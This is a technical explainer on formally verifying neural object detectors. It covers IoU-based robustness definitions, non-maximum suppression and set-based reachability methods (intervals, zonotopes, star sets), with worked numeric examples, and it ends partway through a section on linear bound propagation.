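# Formal verification of object detectors by set-based reachability analysis, compared with testing

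## Detectors, proofs and tests: the background

An object detector is a neural network that finds the objects in an image and returns a box around each one, with a class such as "runway" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Detectors are used in driving systems, robots and surveillance cameras, and aircraft makers study them as a landing aid. A known weakness is that a change too faint for a person to notice can make an object vanish from the output. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) call this object disappearance in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*.

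Formal verification tries to prove mathematically that no such failure exists within stated limits on the change. One family of methods, set-based reachability analysis, passes a set of images through the network at once and computes a set that contains every output the network can give for them. If every output in that set is acceptable, the object stays detected under all of those changes. In testing, the more familiar approach, engineers run the detector on chosen images and check the outputs.

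### From image to list of boxes

Most detectors in the verification literature belong to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family and work in two stages. The first stage is the network itself, which Liu and colleagues describe as producing a fixed number of candidate boxes, each with a centre, a width, a height, a confidence score and one probability per class. An image of an empty sky therefore produces as many candidates as an image of a crowded street, but all the candidates for the empty sky should have low scores.

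*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector whose dense output has 8,400 candidates, each with four numbers for the box and one score per class. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the output for one image is 705,600 numbers. Verification researchers usually work with much smaller detectors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a cut-down YOLO network used in the yearly competition for verification tools. This network takes a colour image of 52 × 52 pixels, divides it into a grid of 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes per cell. It therefore produces 845 candidates of 25 numbers each, or 21,125 outputs.

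Non-maximum suppression (NMS), the second stage, reduces these candidates to a short list by dropping low-scoring boxes and boxes that overlap a higher-scoring box of the same class. NMS is ordinary program code with no trained weights, and most convolutional detectors still depend on it, according to Jocher and colleagues. Their own YOLO26 can work without NMS. Its default output layer returns at most 300 detections directly, though users who want slightly more accuracy can choose the dense output with NMS. If a detector uses NMS, a proof about the first stage alone covers only the candidate boxes, not the final list that the car or aircraft acts on.

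### Intersection over union

A predicted box almost never matches the true box exactly, so there has to be a measure of "close enough". The usual one is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / (area(A) + area(B) − area(A ∩ B))

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. If one 10 × 10 pixel box is shifted 2 pixels to the right of another, the two share 8 × 10 = 80 square pixels and together cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120, so their IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. If the box is also shifted 2 pixels down, the shared area falls to 64, the covered area rises to 136, and the IoU drops to 0.47.

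An object counts as detected when a box of the right class reaches the IoU threshold τ. Elboher, Raviv and colleagues use τ = 0.5 for most of the experiments in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (2024) and call it a common assumption. At that threshold, the object is still detected after the first shift above but missed after the second. The same diagonal shift of 2 pixels on a 100 × 100 box leaves an IoU of 0.92, so a position error that is harmless for a large object can cause a small one to be missed.

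### Perturbation sets

A proof needs an exact statement of which images it covers. This is the perturbation set. The usual choice starts from one image x₀ and admits every image whose pixel values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes it as

C = { x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε }

where the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single value. An 8-bit image has 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Networks commonly receive these values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so one grey level is 1/255, about 0.004. That is a very small change, and it is also a realistic ε in this field: one of the competition's image benchmarks uses exactly 1/255. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, worked with noise of at most 0.002, about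 half a grey level on that scale.

The set is enormous even though ε is small. A 52 × 52 colour image has 8,112 values. At ε = 1/255, each value can stay the same or move up or down one level (ignoring values already at the end of the scale), which gives 3 to the power 8,112 different images, a number with 3,871 digits. The set in the formula is even larger because it also contains every fractional value in between.

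Cohen and colleagues also use sets that describe changes in brightness, which add the same amount to every pixel, and in contrast, which multiply every pixel by the same factor. Each of these sets has one free number instead of thousands. In the 2026 competition, one benchmark has sets ranging from a change to a single pixel to a change in all 150,528 values of an image, and another covers what a camera sees when it moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. All of these sets surround one particular image, so a proof for one photograph of a runway does not carry over to the next.

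### Which parts are piecewise linear

The difficulty of the proof depends on the functions inside the detector. The most convenient nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Everything else in a plain convolutional network is a weighted sum plus a constant. For example, a tiny network might compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Only the first ReLU is active when x is positive, so the output is x, and only the second is active when x is negative, so the output is −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value |x|, whose graph is two straight pieces that meet at 0.

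Large ReLU networks have the same structure in more dimensions. They are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions, one for each pattern of active ReLUs that can occur, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input (plus a constant). Standard methods for linear inequalities can decide whether the output ever breaks a linear rule within one region, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ patterns to check. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

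Several parts of a detector do not fit this description. The confidence and class scores usually come from a sigmoid, a smooth curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sigmoid causes limited difficulty because it always rises with its input, so a confidence exceeds 0.5 exactly when the raw score exceeds 0.

Box decoding can be worse for verification. In many recent YOLO versions, the network outputs typically 16 raw numbers for each side of a box. Softmax, a curved function, turns them into weights that add up to 1, and the distance to that side is the weighted average of the numbers 0 to 15. Jocher and colleagues removed this step from YOLO26 to make the model lighter and to free it from a limit on box size. This also leaves one fewer curved function between image and box.

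Verifying a detector also involves IoU, which multiplies coordinates to get areas and divides one area by another. Cohen and colleagues point out that IoU is not convex, concave or piecewise linear. To verify that a classifier keeps an image's label, it is enough to show that the score of the right class stays above each of the other scores, which takes only linear comparisons. In a detector, NMS adds further IoU comparisons between the candidates and returns a list whose length varies from image to image.

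### One input or every input

A test runs the complete detector, including NMS, on one image and checks whether the pedestrian is in the output. If the pedestrian is missing, the failure is real and anyone can reproduce it. Neither a pass nor a failure shows what the detector will do on another image, even one that differs by a single grey level.

A proof establishes that the detector still detects the object for every x in C. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample. Elboher and colleagues express this as a query for an image in the perturbation set whose output violates the desired property. If no such image exists, the property holds throughout the set.

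Engineers can replace random test images with an attack such as projected gradient descent, which adjusts the pixels step by step in whatever direction most damages the output. An attack that fails thousands of times is some evidence of robustness, but not proof, because it has still checked only a sample of the possible images. The competition includes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers deliberately planted counterexamples that are hard to find with standard attacks. A tool that reported a property as proven because an attack had failed would get those problems wrong.

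Results for classifiers show the gap between test accuracy and what can be proved. Ladner and colleagues report on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and was trained with the aim of making proofs possible. It classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could also prove that the answer stays the same under every change of up to two grey levels in each value of the image. For another 6.6%, the verifier ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

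A probabilistic guarantee is stronger than a test result but weaker than a proof. Liu and colleagues define one for detectors in which, with a stated confidence, the object stays detected in at least a given share of the images drawn from a distribution over C. Even a very small remaining share can contain a real failure.

### The three answers of a verifier

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means that the property holds on the whole perturbation set. "Refuted" means that it fails somewhere in the set, and a good verifier also returns a counterexample, an image in the set on which the property fails. "Unknown" means that the tool could not decide, or ran out of time or memory. The names vary between papers. Because the query is a search for a counterexample, many tools report "sat" (satisfiable) when the detector fails and "unsat" when it is safe. *FAME* (2026), a paper on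 explaining network decisions, describes this convention.

A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, because one can run the network on it. The competition's organisers do this, and when two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must produce an image that passes the check. There is no check this simple for a "proved" answer, so the user depends on the verifier being right. Because wrong answers matter so much, a tool loses 150 points for an incorrect result, while it earns 10 for a correct proof or counterexample and none for "unknown".

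*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. People normally also expect a complete verifier to refute every false property, given enough time. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey of the field, includes this in its definition by requiring that a complete method never return "unknown".

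Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete because they over-approximate the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs the network gives on the perturbation set. The over-approximation is a simpler set that contains every reachable output and possibly some outputs that never occur. Suppose the true IoU of a predicted box ranges from 0.55 to 0.80 over the perturbation set, and the verifier computes a range of 0.45 to 0.85. At τ = 0.5 the object is always detected, but the verifier must return "unknown" because its computed range extends below the threshold. If it had computed a range of 0.52 to 0.82, it would have proved that the object is always detected, and the proof would have been valid even though that range is wider than the true one.

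Underestimating the range of possible outputs, by contrast, makes verification unsound. SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, runs the network on many sampled inputs and searches for the extremes of the output. The range it computes lies inside the true range, so an output just outside the computed range can still violate the property. Its developer describes its "unsat" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

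Elboher and colleagues present a complete method for verifying detectors and compare it with faster, incomplete methods based on over-approximation. The comparison used 680 queries about locating a handwritten digit, with a limit of five minutes per query. The complete method proved 183, refuted 240 and left 257 undecided. The best of the faster methods proved 240, refuted none and left 440 undecided. The complete method therefore settled far more queries within the time limit, but only because it found counterexamples, as it proved fewer properties than the best incomplete method.

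### From collision avoidance to detectors

Until 2017, dedicated verification tools could handle only networks with a single hidden layer and about 10 to 20 hidden nodes. That year, Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, an algorithm for linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. They applied it to 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs. They proved, among other properties, that the network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, combined a linear approximation of the whole network with a search over the states of its nodes, and tested the method on collision avoidance and handwritten digits.

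Image classifiers then became the main subject, and from 2020 the yearly competition gave tool developers a shared set of problems to solve. Its largest image classifier, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. Detectors came later, with a small YOLO network in the 2023 competition, and the property to be verified there concerns only the raw candidates. In March 2024 Cohen and colleagues, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, published the first method built around IoU, motivated by runway detection. Elboher and colleagues published independent work later that year. Both groups used small networks that predict one box for one object and left out NMS.

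In 2026, Liu and colleagues covered NMS and detectors of practical size by accepting a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. The limits on formal proofs remain. *LipSSD* (July 2026), a paper on making detectors more robust through the design of their layers, describes formal verification as not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets.

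## What it means for a detector to be robust

An image classifier returns one label, so it can fail only by returning the wrong one. An object detector returns a list of boxes with class labels, so it can miss an object, give it the wrong class, put its box in the wrong place or draw a box where there is no object. Researchers have therefore used "robust" to describe several different properties of detectors.

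Let G₁, …, Gₘ be the true boxes in an image, and let D₁(x), …, Dₙ(x) be the boxes that the detector returns on image x, each with a class. The number n can change from image to image. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". As before, C is the perturbation set and τ is the IoU threshold.

### Missed, mislabelled and invented objects

Elboher and colleagues define three failures. In a misdetection, the detector misses a real object. A detector is robust to misdetection if

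∀x ∈ C: n ≥ m, and ∀i ∃j: IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ(x)) > τ

In words: on every image in the set, there are at least as many boxes as objects, and every object has some box that overlaps it enough. The class plays no part. Robustness to misclassification adds it:

∀x ∈ C: n ≥ m, and ∀i ∃j: IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ(x)) > τ and class(Dⱼ(x)) = class(Gᵢ)

Any detector with this property is also robust to misdetection. For an invented object, which they call overdetection, the true and predicted boxes swap roles:

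∀x ∈ C: n ≤ m, and ∀j ∃i: IoU(Gᵢ, Dⱼ(x)) > τ and class(Dⱼ(x)) = class(Gᵢ)

A user needs protection against both false detections and missed objects, because a useless detector can avoid either error alone. A detector that always returned an empty list would never make a false detection, and one that covered every image with boxes of every class would never miss an object.

The conditions on n and m matter when objects stand close together. Suppose two pedestrians have true boxes of 10 × 10 pixels, one 2 pixels to the right of the other. A single predicted box placed exactly on the left pedestrian has an IoU of 1 with that pedestrian and 0.67 with the neighbour, so at τ = 0.5 it counts as a detection of both. The condition n ≥ m rejects this single box, but a stray second box on a lamp post would be enough to satisfy the condition.

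*Formal Verification of Object Detection* (Raviv, Elboher and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the same study, used a stricter rule, which requires each predicted box to match exactly one true box and each true box to match exactly one predicted box. If a match means an IoU above τ, even a perfect pair of boxes for the two pedestrians breaks this rule, because each box matches both people. That version also defines a much weaker property, that the detector finds at least one of the objects. The printed condition for this property is that a sum of ReLU outputs is at least 0, which is always true. The condition should be that the sum is greater than 0.

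None of these complications affected the experiments, because Elboher and colleagues restricted them to one true box G and one predicted box D(x). Robustness to misdetection then shrinks to

∀x ∈ C: IoU(G, D(x)) > τ

and they treat overdetection as the same property, since a single box in the wrong place both misses the object and invents one.

The restriction to one box also makes misclassification easier to verify, because place and class can be checked separately. The box is right on every image exactly when its place is right on every image and its class is right on every image. The algorithm therefore runs separate queries for place and class, doubling the time limit until it has an answer, and reports the detector safe only if both queries return safe. With several boxes, this split would be wrong because both queries could succeed even though no box was right. For example, one box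 could be on the pedestrian but labelled "cyclist", while another was on a tree but labelled "pedestrian".

### The top-scoring box and the final list

Cohen and colleagues define stability through a single box, the candidate b¹(x) with the highest objectness, which is the network's estimate of the probability that the box contains an object. The detector is stable with threshold t if

min over x ∈ C of IoU(G, b¹(x)) ≥ t

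Requiring the minimum IoU over all the images to be at least t is the same as requiring an IoU of at least t on every image. A lower bound of 0.71 on that minimum therefore proves stability for every t up to 0.71. The definition omits the object's class because runways are the only kind of object involved. It also ignores lower-scoring boxes, so a false detection of a second runway would not count against the detector as long as it scored below the box for the real one.

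The definition refers to the candidate with the "highest objectness" and assumes that candidates arrive sorted by score, but a YOLO network outputs them in the fixed order of its grid. The top candidate can come from one grid cell on the original image and from a neighbouring cell on a slightly changed one. A verifier that computed a range only for the original top candidate would then bound the wrong box on some images. The networks that Cohen and colleagues tested avoid this problem because they have only four outputs, the coordinates of one box.

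Liu and colleagues state their property on the list that remains after NMS. Let F be the network and N the NMS step, so that N(F(x)) is the final list for image x. An object with true box G does not disappear if

∀x ∈ C ∃ box ∈ N(F(x)): IoU(box, G) ≥ τ and class(box) = class(G)

An empty list counts as a failure. For full-sized detectors, the probabilistic version of the property is verified: with confidence at least 1 − β, the condition after "∀x ∈ C" holds with probability at least 1 − α. The property covers one object at a time and does not limit detections of objects that aren't there, which are treated as a separate threat.

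### The order of the quantifiers

Call a candidate box good on an image if it has the right class, a high enough confidence and an IoU of at least τ with the true box. There are two ways to combine "some candidate" with "every image":

- **Some-candidate property:** ∀x ∃j: candidate j is good on x.
- **Fixed-candidate property:** ∃j ∀x: candidate j is good on x.

The fixed-candidate property implies the some-candidate property, because the fixed candidate meets the requirement on every image. The converse is false, as an example with two candidates shows. Suppose the true box is 10 × 10 pixels and the perturbation changes the image's brightness according to a single parameter t between −1 and 1. Candidate A lies 2 + 2t pixels to the right of the true box, and candidate B lies 2 − 2t pixels to the left. Both have the right size, class and confidence.

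| Brightness t | Offset of A | IoU of A | Offset of B | IoU of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0 pixels | 1.00 | 4 pixels | 0.43 |
| 0 | 2 pixels | 0.67 | 2 pixels | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 pixels | 0.43 | 0 pixels | 1.00 |

At every brightness, one of the two offsets is at most 2 pixels, so the better candidate always has an IoU of at least 0.67 and the some-candidate property holds at τ = 0.5. The fixed-candidate property fails because A's IoU is below τ at t = 1 and B's is below τ at t = −1.

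Something similar could happen in a real detector when an object's centre lies near the border between two grid cells. *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced YOLO, makes the cell that contains the centre responsible for detecting the object. A small change to the image might strengthen one cell's candidate and weaken its neighbour's without harming the user.

The top-box property of Cohen and colleagues also implies that every image has at least one good candidate, but it neither implies nor follows from the fixed-candidate property. If the candidate with the larger overlap always scored higher in the example, the top box would always be good, even though neither candidate is good on every image. The top-box property can also fail when one candidate is good on every image, because a badly placed box may outscore it.

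This difference affects what a verifier can prove. Suppose a tool computes a separate range for each candidate and finds that the IoU of A can be anything from 0.43 to 1, and the same for B. These ranges allow both boxes to be at 0.43 together. That never happens in reality, but the tool has discarded the link between the boxes, so it must return "unknown". In general, if the over-approximation lets every candidate vary independently, it can combine a bad value for each candidate into one output, so the some-candidate property holds on it only if one fixed candidate is good throughout. To prove the property in other cases, a verifier has to track how the candidates vary together. The NMS check of Liu and colleagues also looks for one fixed candidate, which is sufficient for their property but not necessary.

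### What the competition checks

Ladner and colleagues describe the property in the verification competition's YOLO benchmark as verified if "there is at least one bounding box successfully predicting the same object" under any allowed perturbation. At first sight, this could mean one box for all perturbed images or a possibly different box for each.

The competition's rules suggest the some-candidate property, because under them a counterexample is a single image. A counterexample to "at least one box" is an image on which every candidate fails. If no such image exists, every image has a good candidate.

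Refuting the fixed-candidate property, by contrast, requires a bad image for each candidate. These can be different images, as t = 1 and t = −1 are in the example, so with 845 candidates the refutation could need 845 images. The competition's original specification language could not express properties that involve several runs of the same network, so a single query could not have stated this refutation. The argument depends on the specification listing several candidates, because with only one the two properties would be identical.

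The benchmark's description includes a threshold for the confidence score but mentions none for IoU. In *You Only Look Once*, the confidence score is the network's prediction of how well its box overlaps a true box. A perturbation can move the box while leaving that prediction high, so proving that the confidence stays above 0.5 does not prove that the actual IoU does.

### From raw outputs to what the user sees

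Even with a true IoU condition, a property of the raw candidates does not determine which boxes are in the final list. For example, suppose the true box is again 10 × 10 pixels. Candidate A lies 3 pixels to its right, with an IoU of 0.54 and a confidence of 0.6, so it is good at τ = 0.5. Candidate B has the same class and lies 5 pixels to the right, with an IoU of 0.33 and a confidence of 0.7. The two candidates are 2 pixels apart, so their IoU with each other is 0.67. This exceeds the overlap limit of 0.45 that Liu and colleagues set for NMS, so NMS keeps B, which has the higher confidence, and removes A. The user receives one badly placed box. If this happens anywhere in C, the object disappears there, even though the raw outputs contain a good candidate.

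If the confidence thresholds match, a counterexample on the raw outputs is also a failure of the whole detector. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes boxes but never creates or moves them, so if no raw candidate is good on some image, no box in the final list is good either. A proof of robustness on the raw outputs does not cover NMS, which must still be verified.

The raw outputs are of little use for checking whether a detector invents objects, because the competition network's 845 candidates would break the condition n ≤ m on any ordinary photograph. Overdetection is only meaningful after low-scoring boxes and duplicates have been removed.

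### A true box that stays where it is

All of these definitions compare the prediction with a true box that is the same for every image in C. Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume that the perturbation does not move the true box. This is reasonable for faint noise and changes in brightness or contrast, which do not move anything in the picture.

A fixed true box is wrong for a camera that turns or shifts. If the movement shifts a 10-pixel-wide object 4 pixels to the right in the image, a correct detector moves its box by 4 pixels too. The moved box's IoU with the old true box drops to 0.43, so a verifier using the fixed box would report a missed object. A faulty detector that left its box in place would pass. For such perturbations, the property needs a true box G(x) that depends on the image, and the verifier needs a description of how G(x) moves.

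The choice of true box is partly a convention. In their handwritten-digit experiments, Cohen and colleagues paste each 28 × 28 digit image somewhere on a black background and use the image's frame as the true box. The frame is the same size for a thin 1 as for a wide 0, so a box drawn tightly around the 1 would score badly.

Measuring against the true box also mixes the detector's original accuracy with the effect of the perturbation. The runway detector of Elboher and colleagues had a mean IoU of 0.52, so its IoU was probably below τ = 0.5 on many unperturbed images. For any such image, x₀ itself is a counterexample, so a result of "refuted" is not evidence that the detector is sensitive to noise.

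One alternative is to compare each perturbed detection with the detection on the original image, as Raviv and colleagues do in their description of mislocalization attacks. This isolates the effect of the perturbation, but a detector can pass even if its box is in the wrong place, as long as the box stays there. A small error in the original detection can also add to a small shift from the perturbation. Suppose the original detection is 2 pixels to the right of a 10 × 10 true box (IoU 0.67) and the perturbation moves it 3 pixels further right. The new box still has an IoU of 0.54 with the original detection, but only 0.33 with the true box.

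### One object at a time

Cohen and colleagues assume an airport with a single runway. Elboher and colleagues' formulas cover several objects, but their experiments do not. The tested networks always return exactly one box, so the experiments could not test for too many or too few boxes. Such a network would also draw a box on an image with no runway.

Liu and colleagues use 100 ordinary photographs with several objects each, more than 520 in total, and give each object its own query. If each of five objects is proven to stay detected under every perturbation in C, then all five stay detected together. Probabilistic guarantees weaken when combined. If each of five objects may be missed in up to 2% of the sampled images, and the misses fall on different images, then up to 10% of the images may be missing at least one object. Separate queries also don't check whether each object has its own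 box, so the single box on the two neighbouring pedestrians would pass both queries.

### The choice of τ

The conventional τ = 0.5 is generous. If a box of the right size slides sideways off an object of width w, its IoU stays at or above τ up to a distance of

w · (1 − τ) / (1 + τ)

At τ = 0.5, a box of the correct size can be shifted sideways by up to a third of its width and still pass, which is 33 pixels for an object 100 pixels wide. At τ = 0.7, the limit is about 18 pixels. A box that covers only the left half of a runway has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so it passes the test of Cohen and colleagues at τ = 0.5, although their intended system is meant to work out the aircraft's position from the runway and they ask for a tight box.

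The choice of τ changes the results considerably. Elboher and colleagues raised τ from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 for a traffic-sign detector. With ε = 0.01, the number of images with a counterexample rose from 4 to 28 to 58. With ε = 0.0001, the number of images proved robust fell from 100 to 84 to 55. The network and the perturbations were the same for every τ, so a count of "robust" images means little unless τ is reported with it.

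## How reachable sets pass through a piecewise-linear network

To prove any of these properties, set-based tools push the whole perturbation set C through the network one layer at a time. They compute the set of values that can occur after the first layer, use it as the input to the second layer, and continue to the output. If the layers are L₁, …, Lₖ, the reachable set is Lₖ(… L₂(L₁(C)) …).

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how the methods differ. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

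y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The property to prove is y ≤ 2.5. It holds because y never exceeds 2, but most of the methods below cannot prove it.

### Boxes, zonotopes and stars

The simplest way to describe a set is a box, which gives each value its own interval:

{ x : lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every i }

A box takes little memory, but it cannot express any link between two values. A zonotope can. It has a centre c and directions v₁, …, vₘ, and contains every point that one can reach from the centre by adding each direction with a weight between −1 and 1:

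{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : −1 ≤ αⱼ ≤ 1 for every j }

The weights α are free variables, separate from the network's trained weights. Two values that depend on the same α vary together, and a box loses this link. The range of a single value extends on either side of its centre by the sum of the absolute sizes of that value's entries in the directions.

A star set has the same centre and directions but allows any linear constraints on the weights, which a matrix P and a vector q list:

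{ c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Pα ≤ q }

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues show in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* that stars can represent every bounded convex polyhedron. Zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, so they cannot represent even a triangle. But finding the range of a value in a star requires linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression under linear constraints. Solvers handle one linear program quickly, but a verifier may need to solve thousands.

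*Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) applies the same formula to convolutional networks, with images in place of vectors. An ImageStar has an anchor image c and generator images v₁, …, vₘ, all with the same height, width and number of channels. In the paper's example, one pixel of a 4 × 4 grey image can change by up to 2 in either direction. The anchor is the original image, the only generator is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and the constraint is −2 ≤ α ≤ 2. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a verification tool built on stars, extends the formula to video by adding a dimension for the frames.

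The usual perturbation sets fit this form. Changes in brightness need one generator, an image with the value 1 everywhere. Changes in contrast also need only one, the original image x₀. Independent noise on every pixel value needs far more, one for each value. For the 52 × 52 colour images of the competition's YOLO benchmark, that means 8,112 generators with 8,112 values each, or about 66 million numbers before the first layer.

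### Layers that map a star exactly

A fully connected layer computes Wx + b, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Applying it to a point of a star gives

W(c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) + b = (Wc + b) + α₁(Wv₁) + … + αₘ(Wvₘ)

The verifier therefore applies the layer to the centre and, without the constant b, to each direction, and leaves the constraints on α unchanged. The result is another star that contains exactly the reachable values. The same method works for convolution and average pooling, which are also weighted sums, and for batch normalisation, which in a trained network only rescales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts.

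In the example, the first layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The input set is a square with centre (0, 0) and directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The layer turns these directions into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the new set is a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2).

Intervals keep only the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂, each from −2 to 2, which give a square with twice the area of the diamond. The square's corner (2, 2) cannot occur because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

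### Splitting a star at a ReLU

Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that the input z of a ReLU takes on the current set. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs 0. In both cases it is linear on the set, so the star stays exact. Only unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, cause difficulty.

An exact method splits the star at z = 0, which adds one linear constraint on α to each part. The part with z ≥ 0 is otherwise unchanged, and in the part with z ≤ 0 the verifier sets this coordinate to 0 in the centre and in every direction. Both parts are still stars, and their union is exactly the set of possible outputs. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear* (2023) applies star sets to other piecewise-linear activation functions.

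Both ReLUs in the example are unstable, so the exact method ends with four stars:

| Active ReLUs | Part of the input square | y | Range of y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | x₁ ≥ \|x₂\| | 2x₁ | [0, 2] |
| First only | x₂ ≥ \|x₁\| | x₁ + x₂ | [0, 2] |
| Second only | x₂ ≤ −\|x₁\| | x₁ − x₂ | [0, 2] |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ −\|x₂\| | 0 | [0, 0] |

The largest possible output is therefore 2, which proves y ≤ 2.5.

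### Enclosing a ReLU instead

To avoid splitting, an approximate method adds a new weight β for the output of the unstable ReLU and constrains it by three inequalities:

β ≥ 0, β ≥ z, β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The first two constraints hold because ReLU(z) is never below 0 or below z. The third bounds ReLU(z) above by the straight line between the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Together they enclose the graph in a triangle, so the method is called the triangle relaxation. The verifier keeps a single star, with one more weight and three more constraints for every unstable neuron.

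With l = −2 and u = 2, the third inequality becomes β ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding it up for the two ReLUs gives

y = β₁ + β₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The approximate star reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. Both ReLUs receive 1 there and should output 1, but the triangle allows each to output 1.5. The lower end of the range is 0, since neither β can be negative.

A zonotope cannot hold a triangle, so the standard method uses a parallelogram. It replaces ReLU(z) by

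λz + μ + μα_new, with λ = u/(u − l), μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and −1 ≤ α_new ≤ 1

The parallelogram always has twice the area of the triangle. In the example, λ and μ are both 0.5, and the sum of the two outputs is y = α₁ + 1 + 0.5α₃ + 0.5α₄, where α₁ is the weight that represents x₁, and α₃ and α₄ are the new weights. This sum ranges from −1 to 3. The range includes negative values, which a sum of two ReLUs cannot take, because the parallelogram extends below 0.

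| Method | Computed range of y | Proves y ≤ 2.5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | No |
| Standard zonotope | [−1, 3] | No |
| Approximate star | [0, 3] | No |
| Exact star | [0, 2] | Yes |

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) analyze the same network for inputs between 0 and 1, where only the second ReLU is unstable. They get a range of [0, 3] because they use a parallelogram twice as tall as necessary. The standard parallelogram gives [0, 2.5], which would be just tight enough to prove the property. Both ranges are sound because they contain the true range, which is still [0, 2].

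The choice of shape also matters in larger networks, because the excess added at each layer carries into the next. In their star-set study, Tran and colleagues compared the methods on 17 properties that hold for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Approximate stars proved 16 of them and zonotopes proved 5, though zonotopes were much faster.

### Max pooling

A max-pooling layer keeps the largest value in each small block of an image. Like a ReLU, it is piecewise linear, and within a block it stays linear as long as the same pixel is the largest. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the general case, in which pixel k supplies the output exactly where xₖ − xᵢ ≥ 0 for every other pixel i in the block. These constraints are linear, so a verifier can split the set into one part for each pixel that could be the largest.

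In the 4 × 4 example from the ImageStar study, one 2 × 2 block contains the values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0, with α between −2 and 2. The first value is the largest for α ≥ −1, and the second for α ≤ −1. The exact method produces one ImageStar for each case. The approximate method introduces a new weight β with

β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3, β ≤ 6

The upper limit is the highest value in the block, so it is loose. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but β can be anything up to 6. A slanted line like the one used for the ReLU, β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α, would also be valid and give a limit of 3 at α = −2.

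Exact max pooling can create more sets than ReLUs. With 2 × 2 blocks, each output pixel may have four candidates for the maximum, so n output pixels can produce 4ⁿ sets in the worst case.

### Relaxed stars

A verifier needs l and u before it can handle a ReLU. In a star, finding them exactly takes two linear programs per neuron, and these programs grow as the layers add weights and constraints. An earlier version of the star-based tool, described in *NNV* (2020), avoids many of them with a quick estimate that uses only the range of each weight and ignores the constraints that link the weights. If the estimate shows that a neuron is stable, the tool skips the linear programs for that neuron.

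Relaxed stars use the quick estimate even for some neurons that it leaves unstable. A relaxation factor sets the share of linear programs that the verifier skips. Skipping them makes the ranges and the triangles wider. The relaxed star contains the approximate star, which contains the exact set (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*). With a relaxation factor of 0, the relaxed and approximate stars are the same.

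Suppose the example network had another layer with a ReLU whose input is y − 3.5. A linear program on the approximate star gives y a range of [0, 3], so this ReLU is always inactive. The quick estimate gives each β a range of [0, 2] and therefore y a range of [0, 4]. This makes the ReLU look unstable, so the verifier adds a triangle for a neuron that always outputs 0.

### Linear bound propagation

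CROWN and its successors compute similar bounds without building a set. For each unstable ReLU, they choose one line below the graph and one above it. They then work backwards from an output, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until only the inputs remain. In the example, the upper line z/2 + 1 gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, as before. The lower line can be any az with a between 0 and 1. Setting a = 0 gives y ≥ 0, while a = 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2.

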